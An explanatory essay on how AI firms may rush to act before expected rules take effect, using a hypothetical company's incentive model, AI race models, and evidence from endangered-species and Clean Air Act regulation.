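# Racing to act before the rules settle in AI development

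## What it means to act before a rule settles

Governments usually regulate a new technology in stages. They signal that a rule is coming, debate its text, adopt it, and set a date for it to take effect, often months or years later. Anyone who expects the rule can act before that date and try to keep the gains afterward. In AI development, the issue arises with training data, model releases, chip purchases and data center sites.

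Suppose a small company, Fenwick, wants to build a model that drafts insurance letters, and needs forty million pages of text from the web to train it. It could copy them this month for the price of some storage and two engineers' time. A legislature is debating a bill that would require a license from the owner of each page but exempt any model trained before the law takes effect. If Fenwick copies the pages now and the bill passes unchanged, it will own a model that later competitors can match only by paying for licenses. If legislators remove the exemption, Fenwick may have to pay for licenses too, or scrap the model and start over. If the bill fails, Fenwick will have hurried for nothing, and probably trained on worse data than it would have chosen with another six months. If it waits, it will lose half a year of sales, but it won't have to guess what the law will be.

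Fenwick has to guess during a *gray period*, when a rule is expected, disputed, or already adopted by a legislature, but is not yet binding. A *rush* is action that someone brings forward because they expect a rule, beyond what they would have done anyway.

### From silence to the courtroom

At first, no rule addresses the new activity in particular. Older law on copyright, privacy and contract still applies, and a firm may do whatever that law allows. Even then, people can see a rule coming. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) traces the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, back to 2018, when the European Commission proposed that the EU develop a regulatory framework. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

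In the United States, a federal agency usually publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment. It then either withdraws the proposal or publishes a final rule with an effective date. Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira (2024), in *Follow the Pipeline*, traced nearly 43,000 such proposals since 1995 and found that the average one spent 29 months pending. Two in three became final rules, after 21 months on average. Agencies dropped the rest after an average of 41 months. A firm therefore has some reason to think that a proposal still pending in its fourth year will never become binding.

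While a rule is still a proposal, a firm has almost all its options open, including changing the proposal. Some companies make changing the law part of their business. More often, firms lobby and adjust at the same time. *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation* (Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues, 2023) found that banks affected by Basel III, the international standards for bank capital that followed the 2008 financial crisis, lobbied against the rule and also changed their financial reporting and business models to reduce their exposure to it.

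Adoption fixes a rule's wording and usually its *effective date*, the day from which it binds. A firm then has a deadline, and can prepare to comply, finish whatever it can under the old rules, or press for more time. Pressing for more time can work, because lawmakers can still change a rule after adopting it. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2024. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it was to take effect in February 2026, and the state later pushed the date back to June 30. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* recounts that lawmakers had been working on revisions since the signing. On May 14, 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, so a firm that had hurried to act before the 2024 law applied would have been trying to beat a law that, as Morrison Foerster (2026) put it, "will not take effect."

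The replacement starts on January 1, 2027, more than two and a half years after the first signing, and that date could be delayed. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have asked the state's attorney general to revisit the detailed rules proposed under it, partly because there is little time to implement them.

Europe's gray period is longer. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those for biometric identification, were to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment granting the delay entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. Until then, firms had to prepare for a deadline that might be postponed. The rules will now apply from December 2027 for some high-risk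 systems and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The later date is ten years after the Commission first proposed a framework.

A rule can also bind before anyone enforces it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, duties for providers of general-purpose AI models apply from August 2025, and enforcement starts a year later. A provider that ignored its duties during that year broke the law, although no regulator could yet act against it.

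In 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the text of the regulations remained unchanged, but enforcement officials had been told not to enforce it. The department also planned to write a replacement, but gave no timeline and did not say what it would contain. This left exporters in a gray period, still bound on paper by the old rule and unable to know what the new one would require.

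Even after legislators settle a rule, courts can reopen it. Colorado's new law will take effect on time "unless delayed by x.AI's pending legal challenge," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. The copyright statute is decades old, but how it applies to AI is still an open question. On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material derived from the legal publisher Westlaw's case summaries to build a search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, the exception that permits some copying without a license. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, sees the ruling as a warning to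 the makers of chatbots and image generators, as the title of Madigan (2026) shows: *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But five weeks after the ruling, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the question as unsettled in US courts.

### What a new rule does about the past

Whether acting early is worthwhile depends heavily on how a rule treats what already exists when it takes effect. *Grandfathering* exempts it, temporarily or permanently. Huber (2019) also describes alternatives in which a government compensates those who must adapt, or gives no relief and perhaps even makes people pay for harm that predates the change. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, lays out a similar range, from compensation and delay to immediate and even retroactive application.

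There is a decent case for grandfathering. Shavell (2008) points out that adjusting to a new rule costs money, and that a firm which complied with the old rule has already delivered part of the benefit. Forcing a plant with an older filter to install a better one adds only the difference between the two. But Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, recounts Kaplow's 1986 argument that promising relief from a desirable legal change weakens people's incentive to prepare for it. Worse, the expectation of grandfathering can set off a race that does more damage than no regulation would, as Costello and Grainger (2022) show for natural resources in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*. The case for an exemption depends heavily on when the exempted thing came into being. Shavell's reasoning suits a plant built in good faith under an earlier standard. It gives much less support to a plant built last month to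 get the exemption, or to an activity with no earlier standard, where there is no past compliance to credit.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, lets a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline keep selling identical units afterward without meeting the new requirements. The exemption lasts until the design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The recitals call this a "grace period," but it has no end date for unchanged systems sold to private buyers. The amendment also moved the deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, which gave firms sixteen more months to sell that first unit.

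Colorado's replacement law applies to consequential decisions made about consumers on or after its effective date, regardless of when a company built the system that helps make them. A company gains little by rushing to deploy a system in 2026, because the law will still cover decisions the system helps make in 2027.

A *vested right* is a legal right to finish a project under the old rules, earned by filing an application, obtaining a permit or starting construction, depending on the place. Drafters of a new rule can leave out grandfathering more easily than they can take away a vested right, because a vested right rests on existing law.

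Governments have several tools to stop a rush. A *cut-off date* is set at or before a rule's announcement, and new action after that date gets no exemption. If the sponsor of the licensing bill had announced it on March 3 and exempted only models trained before March 3, Fenwick would gain nothing by copying pages on March 4. An *interim moratorium* halts an activity while officials write lasting rules. The legislature might, for example, forbid mass copying for six months. *Retroactive liability* makes someone pay for past conduct under a duty that was created or clarified later. Fenwick could copy the pages when no rule forbids it and still owe their owners money three years later.

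### Rivals, borders and breaches

Firms hurry for many reasons, and most of them have nothing to do with regulation. If a competitor plans to launch in June, Fenwick has reason to copy its pages this month even if no legislature has considered the subject. A cut-off date removes the reason to act before a rule settles, but it does not reduce the pressure from a competitor.

Countries also race their rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the idea that a nation must sacrifice AI regulation to stay ahead of others. It reports game-theoretic modeling of five jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU and China, in which strict regulation becomes the best policy when foreign competition is high. A government that loosens its rules because it fears a rival is not rushing in the sense used here, though its choice may prolong the gray period for the firms it governs.

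Instead of rushing to act before a rule settles, a firm can also move elsewhere or change what it does. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that many in the technology industry feared the 2024 law would drive companies away from Colorado. Yew and colleagues describe seed producers who, once the EU regulated genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to breed crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. They call such conduct "avoision" because it complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves the firm money. They expect avoision under the AI Act, citing estimates that compliance could add as much as 17% to development costs, but they found little documentation of it so far.

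Breaking a rule already in force is different from acting before one settles. Under the AI Act, a breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, and no exemption for early movers excuses it. It is easy to tell the two apart when a rule is new and has a start date, but harder when the dispute is over what an old law means. If the courts eventually hold that copying books to train a model infringes copyright, a developer who copied early, hoping for a favorable ruling, will have been breaking the law all along, even though no one could have said so with confidence at the time.

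### How to tell a rush

A firm rushes to act before a rule settles if it would have acted later, or not at all, had nobody expected the rule. Fenwick rushed if its plans from last year scheduled the copying for next spring and it moved the work forward when the bill appeared. If those plans already scheduled the copying for this month, it did not rush, however much it benefits from the exemption. Often only part of an act is rushed. If a firm would have copied ten million pages anyway but copied forty million because of the bill, it rushed thirty million of them.

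Researchers can't observe what firms would have done if they had not expected a rule, so they have to estimate it. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins studied whether recent emissions standards caused firms to buy heavy trucks early. A jump in sales before the deadline is weak evidence by itself, since a strong economy would also produce one. A jump followed by a slump is better evidence because it suggests that buyers made purchases earlier than they otherwise would have. It also helps to compare them with buyers the rule did not affect, or to find a document in which a firm gives its reasons. A jump before the deadline is especially weak evidence in AI, where spending on data and computing has grown so fast that almost any deadline will follow a steep rise.

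Firms may respond to a coming rule by waiting rather than rushing. Chang and colleagues considered the possibility that firms boost production before a rule becomes final, but their results better fit waiting. Firms with more relevant proposals pending cut their capital investment, especially when the proposals covered unfamiliar ground. AI rules cover very unfamiliar ground, which is a reason to expect a good deal of waiting. But this finding is an average over all kinds of federal proposals, including many that offered early movers no exemption, so firms could still rush where they can act quickly and keep the result.

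### What there is to gain early in AI

Training data fits that description well. A developer can copy text, images or recordings before a license becomes necessary. The developer can easily delete the files later, but not what a model has learned from them. The drastic remedy is a *model deletion order*, which requires a developer to destroy a model built on unlawfully obtained data.

Publishing a model is even harder to reverse. A developer that releases *open weights*, the numerical parameters of a trained model that anyone can download, gains users and influence before any release rule exists, and cannot recall the copies. The EU's 2026 amendment reflects this difficulty in its new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. When users get around a system's safeguards, the corrective measures the law expects from the provider depend on how it released the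 system, and the law gives open-source release as an example.

*Compute*, the physical means of training and running AI, consists of chips and the powered buildings that house them. An *export control* is a government limit on selling or sending a technology abroad. A buyer who receives chips before a control takes effect can usually keep running them afterward. The government can block future shipments far more easily than it can recover chips already delivered, though those chips steadily lose value as newer ones come out.

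To act early, a data center developer may only need to file an application before the rules change, if local law lets that filing secure the right to build under the old standards. Officials can refuse a project at little cost to anyone before construction begins. Once the data center is running, closing it means writing off a very large investment, so a government that wants stricter standards will more likely negotiate with the owner over noise, water and electricity.

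## When hurrying pays: the incentive worked out

Whether Fenwick should copy its pages now or wait depends on a few amounts of money and one probability. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how they interact.

The legislature passes a strict licensing rule with probability p. Let V be what copying now is worth to Fenwick if no rule ever comes, before subtracting H, the cost of hurrying, which covers overtime and worse data. If the rule comes after Fenwick has copied, Fenwick keeps a share s of V and, with probability q, owes a penalty F for having acted early, so its expected penalty is qF. If it waits and the rule comes, it must buy licenses and earns only W. If it waits and no rule comes, it copies later and earns V minus D, the cost of the delay.

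Fenwick's expected profit from hurrying is (1 − p)V + p(sV − qF) − H. Its expected profit from waiting is (1 − p)(V − D) + pW. Subtracting one from the other shows that hurrying pays when

(1 − p)D + p(sV − qF − W) > H

The left side is the sum of two terms. The first is the probability that no rule comes, times the delay Fenwick avoids in that case. The second is the probability that a rule does come, times the advantage Fenwick then holds over latecomers.

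Suppose V = 100, W = 40, D = 10, H = 5 and p = 0.5. If the bill fully exempts existing models and carries no penalty, then s = 1 and qF = 0, and the left side is 5 + 30 = 35. Hurrying costs only 5, so Fenwick hurries. Fenwick would break even if only 40% of the value survived the rule (s = 0.4), or if the exemption were complete but the expected penalty were 60. If Fenwick thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying, an expected penalty of 60 requires a fine of 240, more than twice what the copying is worth.

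Fenwick also doesn't need much confidence in the exemption. If it expects to keep either everything or nothing, a 40% chance of keeping everything has the same effect as s = 0.4.

A more likely rule increases the rush only when sV − qF − W is greater than D. With a full exemption, sV − qF − W is 60 and D is 10, so raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the left side from 35 to 55. With s = 0.4, sV − qF − W is 0 and D is still 10, so the same change in p cuts the left side from 5 to 1. At s = 0.5 the two amounts are equal, and the probability of the rule makes no difference.

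The same comparison separates a rush from ordinary haste. With D = 10 and H = 5, Fenwick isn't rushing, because delay costs it more than hurrying and it would copy now even if nobody had proposed a rule. If hurrying cost 20, it would copy now only because of the bill. With a full exemption, any firm in Fenwick's position with H between 10 and 35 would rush. With s = 0.4, the bill instead leads firms with H between 5 and 10 to put off copying that they would otherwise have done now.

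Legislators can make a rush worse by toughening a bill. If they raise the price of licenses so that W falls from 40 to 20, but leave the full exemption alone, the left side rises from 35 to 45. To weaken the incentive, they have to change something else. For example, a cut-off date lowers s, liability raises qF, and a moratorium that holds everyone back at once lowers D.

### When a rival is deciding too

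Delay costs more when a competitor makes use of the time. Suppose Fenwick has one rival, Oakes, with the same choice and the same numbers, except that D is now 0 for a firm whose rival waits and 30 for a firm whose rival hurries. With p still at 0.5 and no penalty, Fenwick's expected profits are:

| Fenwick's choice | Oakes waits | Oakes hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 55 |
| Hurry, with a full exemption (s = 1) | 95 | 95 |
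| Hurry, with a partial exemption (s = 0.4) | 65 | 65 |

With a full exemption, Fenwick does better by hurrying whether or not Oakes does, and the same is true for Oakes. When both hurry, each earns 95, compared with 70 if both had waited, so neither has reason to regret it. The owners of the pages bear the loss because nobody pays them for a license.

With a partial exemption, Fenwick does best by doing whatever Oakes does. Each firm earns 70 if both wait and 65 if both hurry. Both outcomes are stable because neither firm gains by switching alone, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fenwick should wait only if it thinks Oakes is more than two-thirds likely to wait, so a rumor could be enough to make both firms hurry.

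With the partial exemption, a halt that binds both firms therefore leaves each 5 better off than if both had hurried. The firms might ask for it, and neither would want to break it as long as it trusted the other to comply. With the full exemption, the halt leaves each firm 25 worse off. Both will fight it, and if it lapses while the bill is still pending, both will start copying the next day. A halt that binds Fenwick but not Oakes, perhaps because Oakes is in another country, leaves Fenwick with 55, the worst result in the table.

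The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), covers only competition between rivals. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on safety. The less careful the winner was, the more likely a disaster is. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. Here n is the number of teams, μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping, and e is enmity, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance to zero.

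In the same two-team case with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to two in three if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later model, qualifies this result by showing that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they discover they are close. Similarly, Fenwick under the partial exemption would feel less pressure to hurry if it had proof that Oakes hasn't begun copying, and more if it had proof that Oakes has. But neither race model includes a regulator. They help explain why D can be large, and a firm with a large enough D will hurry whether or not anyone expects a rule.

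### How much should survive a new rule

In Fenwick's case, the share s matters more than anything else legislators control. Economists who study legal transitions, or changes from one rule to another, disagree about how large s should be.

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is in many respects like other uncertainty that businesses face. Kaplow's 2003 restatement uses floods as an example. If people expect the government to cover flood losses, they build too much on low ground, because they keep the gains in dry years and pass on the losses in wet ones. A manufacturer that expects relief from a ban on harmful products will likewise make too many of them. On this view, promising Fenwick s = 1 encourages it to do more of what the legislature is about to restrict.

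An exemption can be worth more than the rule would have taken away. Kaplow notes that a ban on only new manufacturers may protect existing ones from competition. In the formula, s then exceeds 1. If Fenwick's exempt model were worth 130 once every later competitor had to buy licenses, the left side would rise from 35 to 50.

Kaplow also argues that paying compensation does less damage than grandfathering, because the harmful activity stops. Delaying a rule does more damage than grandfathering, because it also allows new investment after the rule is adopted. Firms may speed up new projects to get the old treatment, especially if the government then exempts whatever already exists when the rule takes effect. The EU's 2026 amendment combined a delay with such an exemption for high-risk AI systems, though that alone doesn't show that any firm hurried.

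Kaplow would sometimes go further and apply a rule retroactively. If a product was always harmful and the regulator has only just found out, making its producer pay for the earlier harm gives other producers a reason to investigate their own products. If the product became harmful only because circumstances changed, the same policy discourages activity that was harmless at the time. In the dispute over training data, owners could use this distinction to argue that copying harmed them from the start, and developers could use it to argue that the harm began only when models started to compete with the works they were trained on.

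All of this assumes that the new rule is good. Kaplow states that relief from a bad rule can be beneficial, because it weakens the rule's effects.

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives more weight to what firms have already spent. In one example, a firm owns a safety device that holds the risk of an accident at 7%. A new device would cost $20,000 and lower the risk to 5%. If an accident would do $700,000 of harm, the change prevents only $14,000 of expected harm, so the firm should keep the old device. If an accident would do $900,000 of harm, the best new device costs $22,000 and lowers the risk to 4%. This prevents $27,000 of expected harm, so the firm should buy it. The argument applies to lasting equipment but not to repeated precautions, such as inspections, which a firm can change at any time. It also does not apply under strict liability,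 where a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, and so already has reason to weigh the cost of a new device against the harm it would prevent.

Shavell accepts that a firm may deserve an exemption even if no earlier standard applied to it, because refitting an old factory can cost far more than designing a new one properly. A developer could make the same argument about retraining a finished model on licensed data. But the example assumes the factory already exists. Once Shavell lets firms choose when to enter an activity, some enter early to get the exemption, and the best amount of grandfathering falls. Shavell and Kaplow are therefore closer on rushes than their general positions suggest.

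Kaplow and Shavell differ more over who can bear the risk. Kaplow relies on insurance and on large companies spreading their losses among many shareholders. In *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, Shavell (2014) replies that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable, because a new rule causes losses to many firms at once. He concludes that governments should usually soften such changes. This is a reasonable argument for helping a firm of Fenwick's size, but a weak one for exempting a company with a million shareholders.

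### The green paradox

The most developed theory of hurrying to act before a rule takes effect comes from the economics of fossil fuels. *Public policies against global warming* (Sinn, 2008) considers an oil field owner who can sell a barrel today and invest the money, or leave the oil in the ground and sell it later. A climate policy that will lower future prices makes waiting less profitable. The owner then has reason to pump sooner, and the policy speeds up the warming it was meant to slow. Sinn calls this the green paradox.

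A policy that also lowers today's price gives owners a reason to wait, so the outcome depends on how its effects are spread over time. A constant tax on the owner's net revenue takes the same share whenever the owner sells, so it doesn't change the timing. *The Green Paradox* (Sinn, 2015) states this as a rule about the "price wedge," the amount by which a policy would lower the producer's price if extraction plans stayed the same. Owners extract sooner if the present value of the wedge grows over time, keep to their plans if it stays constant, and postpone extraction if it shrinks.

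A firm hurries because the rule will treat late action worse than early action, not just because the rule is strict. If the bill left Fenwick with 40 whether it copied before or after the rule, the bill would give it no reason to copy sooner, however expensive the licenses were.

Sinn believes the paradox explains why fossil fuel prices failed to rise after the 1980s, though that is a lot to attribute to one cause. Norman and Schlenker (2024) offer a more precise test in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*. They followed a prediction market on the Waxman-Markey bill, a US climate bill of 2009 and 2010, and found that oil futures prices fell on days when traders thought the bill more likely to pass. Lower prices increase current consumption, and Norman and Schlenker conclude that restricting future use of fossil fuels accelerates present use.

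The size of the effect remains uncertain. *An Introduction to the Green Paradox* (Jensen, Mohlin and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the theory and the evidence available at the time, and found that complications such as extraction costs and limits on how fast producers can pump mostly weaken the case for concern. The limit on pumping matters for the comparison with AI. Fenwick can copy forty million pages in a month, while an oil company needs longer than that to empty a field. A buyer of chips is closer to the oil company, because it has to wait for a factory to make them.

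### When waiting pays more

Uncertainty about a rule can also make a firm hold back. When a step is hard to undo, keeping the choice open until more is known has value, which economists call option value. Shavell cites work on this, including a 1994 book by Dixit and Pindyck, and gives the example of not cutting down a forest before learning its environmental value.

Suppose Fenwick is thinking of building a small computing center for 50. The center would bring in 100 if no rule comes but only 20 under a strict rule, and the odds are even. Building now has an expected profit of 10. If Fenwick waits, it can build only if no rule comes and avoid the loss otherwise. Even if the delay then costs it 10, it earns 40 half the time, for an expected profit of 20, twice that of building now.

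Now suppose the legislature will exempt any center that exists when the rule takes effect. Building now earns 50 for certain, while waiting is still worth 20. The exemption therefore leads the firm to build now instead of waiting, even though the outlay and the odds haven't changed. A firm that waits can still decide not to build, but it loses the chance to build under the old rules. The formula covers both cases if s can be negative when a rule turns an investment into a loss.

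There is good evidence that firms do wait. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, found that climate policies reduced investment by publicly traded oil and gas companies by 6.5% worldwide between 2015 and 2019, and that uncertainty about policy lowered investment too. They present this as evidence against the green paradox, but it is compatible with Norman and Schlenker's findings. Pumping faster from an existing well takes fairly little new money, while opening a new field takes a great deal, and a later policy can make the field worthless.

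Sinn reports a similar split in a study by Bohn and Deacon. Political risk tended to slow oil extraction by discouraging investment in exploration and technology, but frequent coups and constitutional changes tended to speed it up. In medicine, Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that implant patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A company that patents an implant early may still face the new liability on everything it sells later, so it has little to gain by rushing.

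Hurrying is usually the better choice when a firm can act quickly and cheaply and expects to keep most of the result. If the firm must sink a lot of money into something the rule will cover anyway, it usually does better to wait. One firm can do both. Fenwick might copy its pages this month and put off the computing center until the legislature votes.

Fenwick also has to guess which step will qualify for an exemption. If the final text protects models released before a certain date, copying pages early won't secure the exemption unless Fenwick can also finish and release the model in time. A firm that knows a rule is coming but not which step will qualify has much less reason to rush than one that has read a draft.

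### What hurrying costs everyone else

So far the model counts only Fenwick's gains and losses. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast society should adopt a potentially harmful technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so it is best to adopt gradually and leave the sectors with the largest potential damage until last.

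In one numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and half of the sectors that adopt the new technology can't switch back to the old one. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, it is best to take about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it is best to take almost 60. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its greater capabilities would also do more damage in a disaster. Private firms bear only part of that damage, so they adopt too early, and sometimes the most dangerous sectors adopt first.

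Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about conclusions that depend on their assumptions, so the precise numbers deserve little trust. The most questionable assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, some early adoption is worthwhile, but Acemoglu and Lensman leave that possibility to later work.

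They propose a tax on using the technology, highest where firms ignore the most damage and where reversal is least likely. If regulators can't set a different tax for each sector, they can bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. But in the model, both policies are in force from the start, so no firm can act before them. A gray period would change which policies work. If regulators announced the bar in advance and exempted existing users, firms in the most dangerous sectors would have the strongest reason to adopt the technology before the bar began.

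A gray period also matters for the tax. Acemoglu and Lensman treat a tax on use as equivalent to a one-time tax on adoption, but the two are no longer equivalent if regulators announce the tax before it starts. A firm can escape an adoption tax by adopting the day before it starts, but it will owe a use tax for as long as it keeps using the technology.

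## Rushes before environmental and transport rules, and how their gains lasted

The worry about hurrying in AI assumes that people act early when they expect a rule, and that they keep what they gained after the rule arrives. Most AI rules are too new to test either assumption well. American rules on wildlife, air pollution and taxis are older, so researchers have had time to study what people did before the rules took effect and what happened afterward.

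### Cutting pines before the woodpeckers came

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids anyone to harm an endangered animal. Until September 2026, federal regulations defined harm to include damaging an animal's habitat badly enough to kill or injure it. This restriction applied only where the animals lived. Red-cockaded woodpeckers nest in old southern pines, and an owner who cut pines that housed them risked a fine or prison. A neighbor with identical pines but no woodpeckers could cut freely, and once the trees were gone the birds had no reason to come. The neighbor's gray period began when a colony settled within flying distance.

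In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Lueck and Michael worked out when such a neighbor would cut early. Let g be the probability that woodpeckers arrive, d the probability that the government then finds them, and L the income the owner loses if they are found. The owner cuts early when g × d × L is greater than the cost of harvesting the trees before their best age. Fenwick's formula reduces to the same condition if the exemption is complete, early action carries no penalty and delay costs nothing.

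A 1985 federal plan required private owners to protect 60 to 300 acres of pine for each colony. Leaving 200 acres uncut cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 at mid-1990s prices.

To test the prediction, Lueck and Michael used 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina that the US Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners cut 385 of them between the surveys. There was no record of how much each owner feared regulation, so they counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. The birds travel up to 15 miles to find a new home, so more colonies nearby meant a higher risk of regulation. Their estimates control for the age, value and species of the trees, the productivity of the site and the type of owner.

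The table gives the estimated chance that an owner cut a plot during the period. The right-hand column uses the average number of colonies around plots in the Sandhills, the part of the state where the birds are most common.

| Age of the pines | No colonies within 15 miles | 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

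Owners near many colonies also cut their trees younger. An increase from 7 to 171 colonies within 15 miles lowered the age at harvest by 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners changed their plans a lot than that every owner cut three years early. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner, for example, began cutting pines at 40 years instead of 80.

They estimate that owners in the southern coastal plain cut a total of between 5,090 and 15,144 acres to avoid the Act. That is at most 1.6% of the region's suitable private pine, but under ideal conditions the acres lost in the Sandhills alone could have housed 21 to 67 colonies. In the early 1980s, private land in the Sandhills had only 84 colonies.

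The inference has some weak points. The number of colonies within 5 miles did not reliably predict cutting, although owners that close had the most to fear. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of those owners could not cut because woodpeckers already lived on their plots, but the researchers could not identify those plots. They also compared different places rather than the same place before and after a rule, and the Sandhills may differ from the coast in ways the estimates miss, such as the distance to a sawmill, for which they had no data. The Act also kept some owners from cutting trees that birds already occupied. Lueck and Michael could not estimate how many, so they don't know whether the Act reduced the woodpeckers' habitat overall.

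Later work supports the main finding. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang, 2004) used different data and also found more cutting near the birds, especially clear-cutting. *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation* (Byl, 2015) studied North Carolina again and estimated that owners were 25% more likely to harvest mature pines if woodpeckers lived nearby. These studies all concern one bird, whose habitat is easy to recognize and valuable as timber.

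There is less evidence for other species. Adler, in *Anti Conservation Incentives*, a critical review of the Act, describes a study by List, Margolis and Osgood of land near Tucson, Arizona. Owners of land that the government had proposed as critical habitat for a pygmy owl developed it about a year earlier than owners of similar land elsewhere. But Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Species Protection*, found that the Act may have lowered the value of extremely few parcels. These findings can both be true, partly because an owner who clears land in time protects its value. Still, the small number of parcels suggests that most American landowners had little reason to hurry.

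Owners hurried most visibly when officials announced that a restriction was coming. In February 2006, the Fish and Wildlife Service warned the town of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that development threatened its woodpeckers, and began mapping protected habitat. Reason's *Rare Woodpecker Sends Town Running for Chain Saws* quotes a news report that owners crowded into City Hall for permits to clear their lots before the map came out. The city issued 368 logging permits within months. Adler adds that it issued few building permits, so a construction boom is an unlikely explanation. In 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount in a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

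The government can also weaken the incentive to cut early without dropping the rule. Under a "safe harbor" agreement, an owner protects the woodpeckers already on the land and, in return, faces no further restrictions if more arrive. Byl (2019), in *Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act*, found that participation was associated with a drop in harvesting of 7 to 13 percentage points. Owners who volunteer may already have been less eager to cut, though Byl tried to correct for this by comparing them with similar owners. In Fenwick's terms, safe harbor raises W, the value of waiting, instead of penalizing early action.

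An owner who cut in 1988 kept the money, and the habitat is still gone because woodpeckers prefer to nest in pines more than 70 years old. *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Rescinding the Definition of "Harm"* (2026), a final rule in the Federal Register, removed the old definition of "harm" from September 14, 2026, so modifying habitat no longer counts. Opponents have sued, and Fortozo (2026) reported in October, in *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition*, that the Justice Department was defending the change. The legal scholar Deborah Sivas points out in Stanford's *Endangered Species Act 'harm' rule, explained* (2026) that the lawsuits could take years and that owners can legally destroy habitat in the meantime. An owner who expects the courts to restore the old definition therefore has a reason to cut now.

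### The Clean Air Act's exemption for existing plants

In 1977, Congress added a permit program called New Source Review to the Clean Air Act. Anyone who builds a large coal boiler, or substantially modifies one, needs a permit and must cut the boiler's sulfur dioxide emissions by up to 90%. In practice this meant installing a scrubber, which removes sulfur from the exhaust. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. Existing boilers were exempt until their owners substantially modified them.

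Congress expected the exemption to fade away as old plants closed. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) recounts that lawmakers assumed plants lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker thought that most of the 200 coal plants then more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018.

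Some of those boilers would have lasted without the exemption. To isolate its effect, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) accounted for each state's own sulfur rules in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, the published version of the same study. They found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. These figures imply that the annual chance of retirement fell from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates held, half of a group of boilers would close within 17 years without the exemption and within 43 years with it.

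The paper estimates the resulting damage at up to $2.5 billion a year. Its 2022 version estimated up to $65 billion for 1998 alone, so the amount is far less certain than the finding that exempt boilers ran longer.

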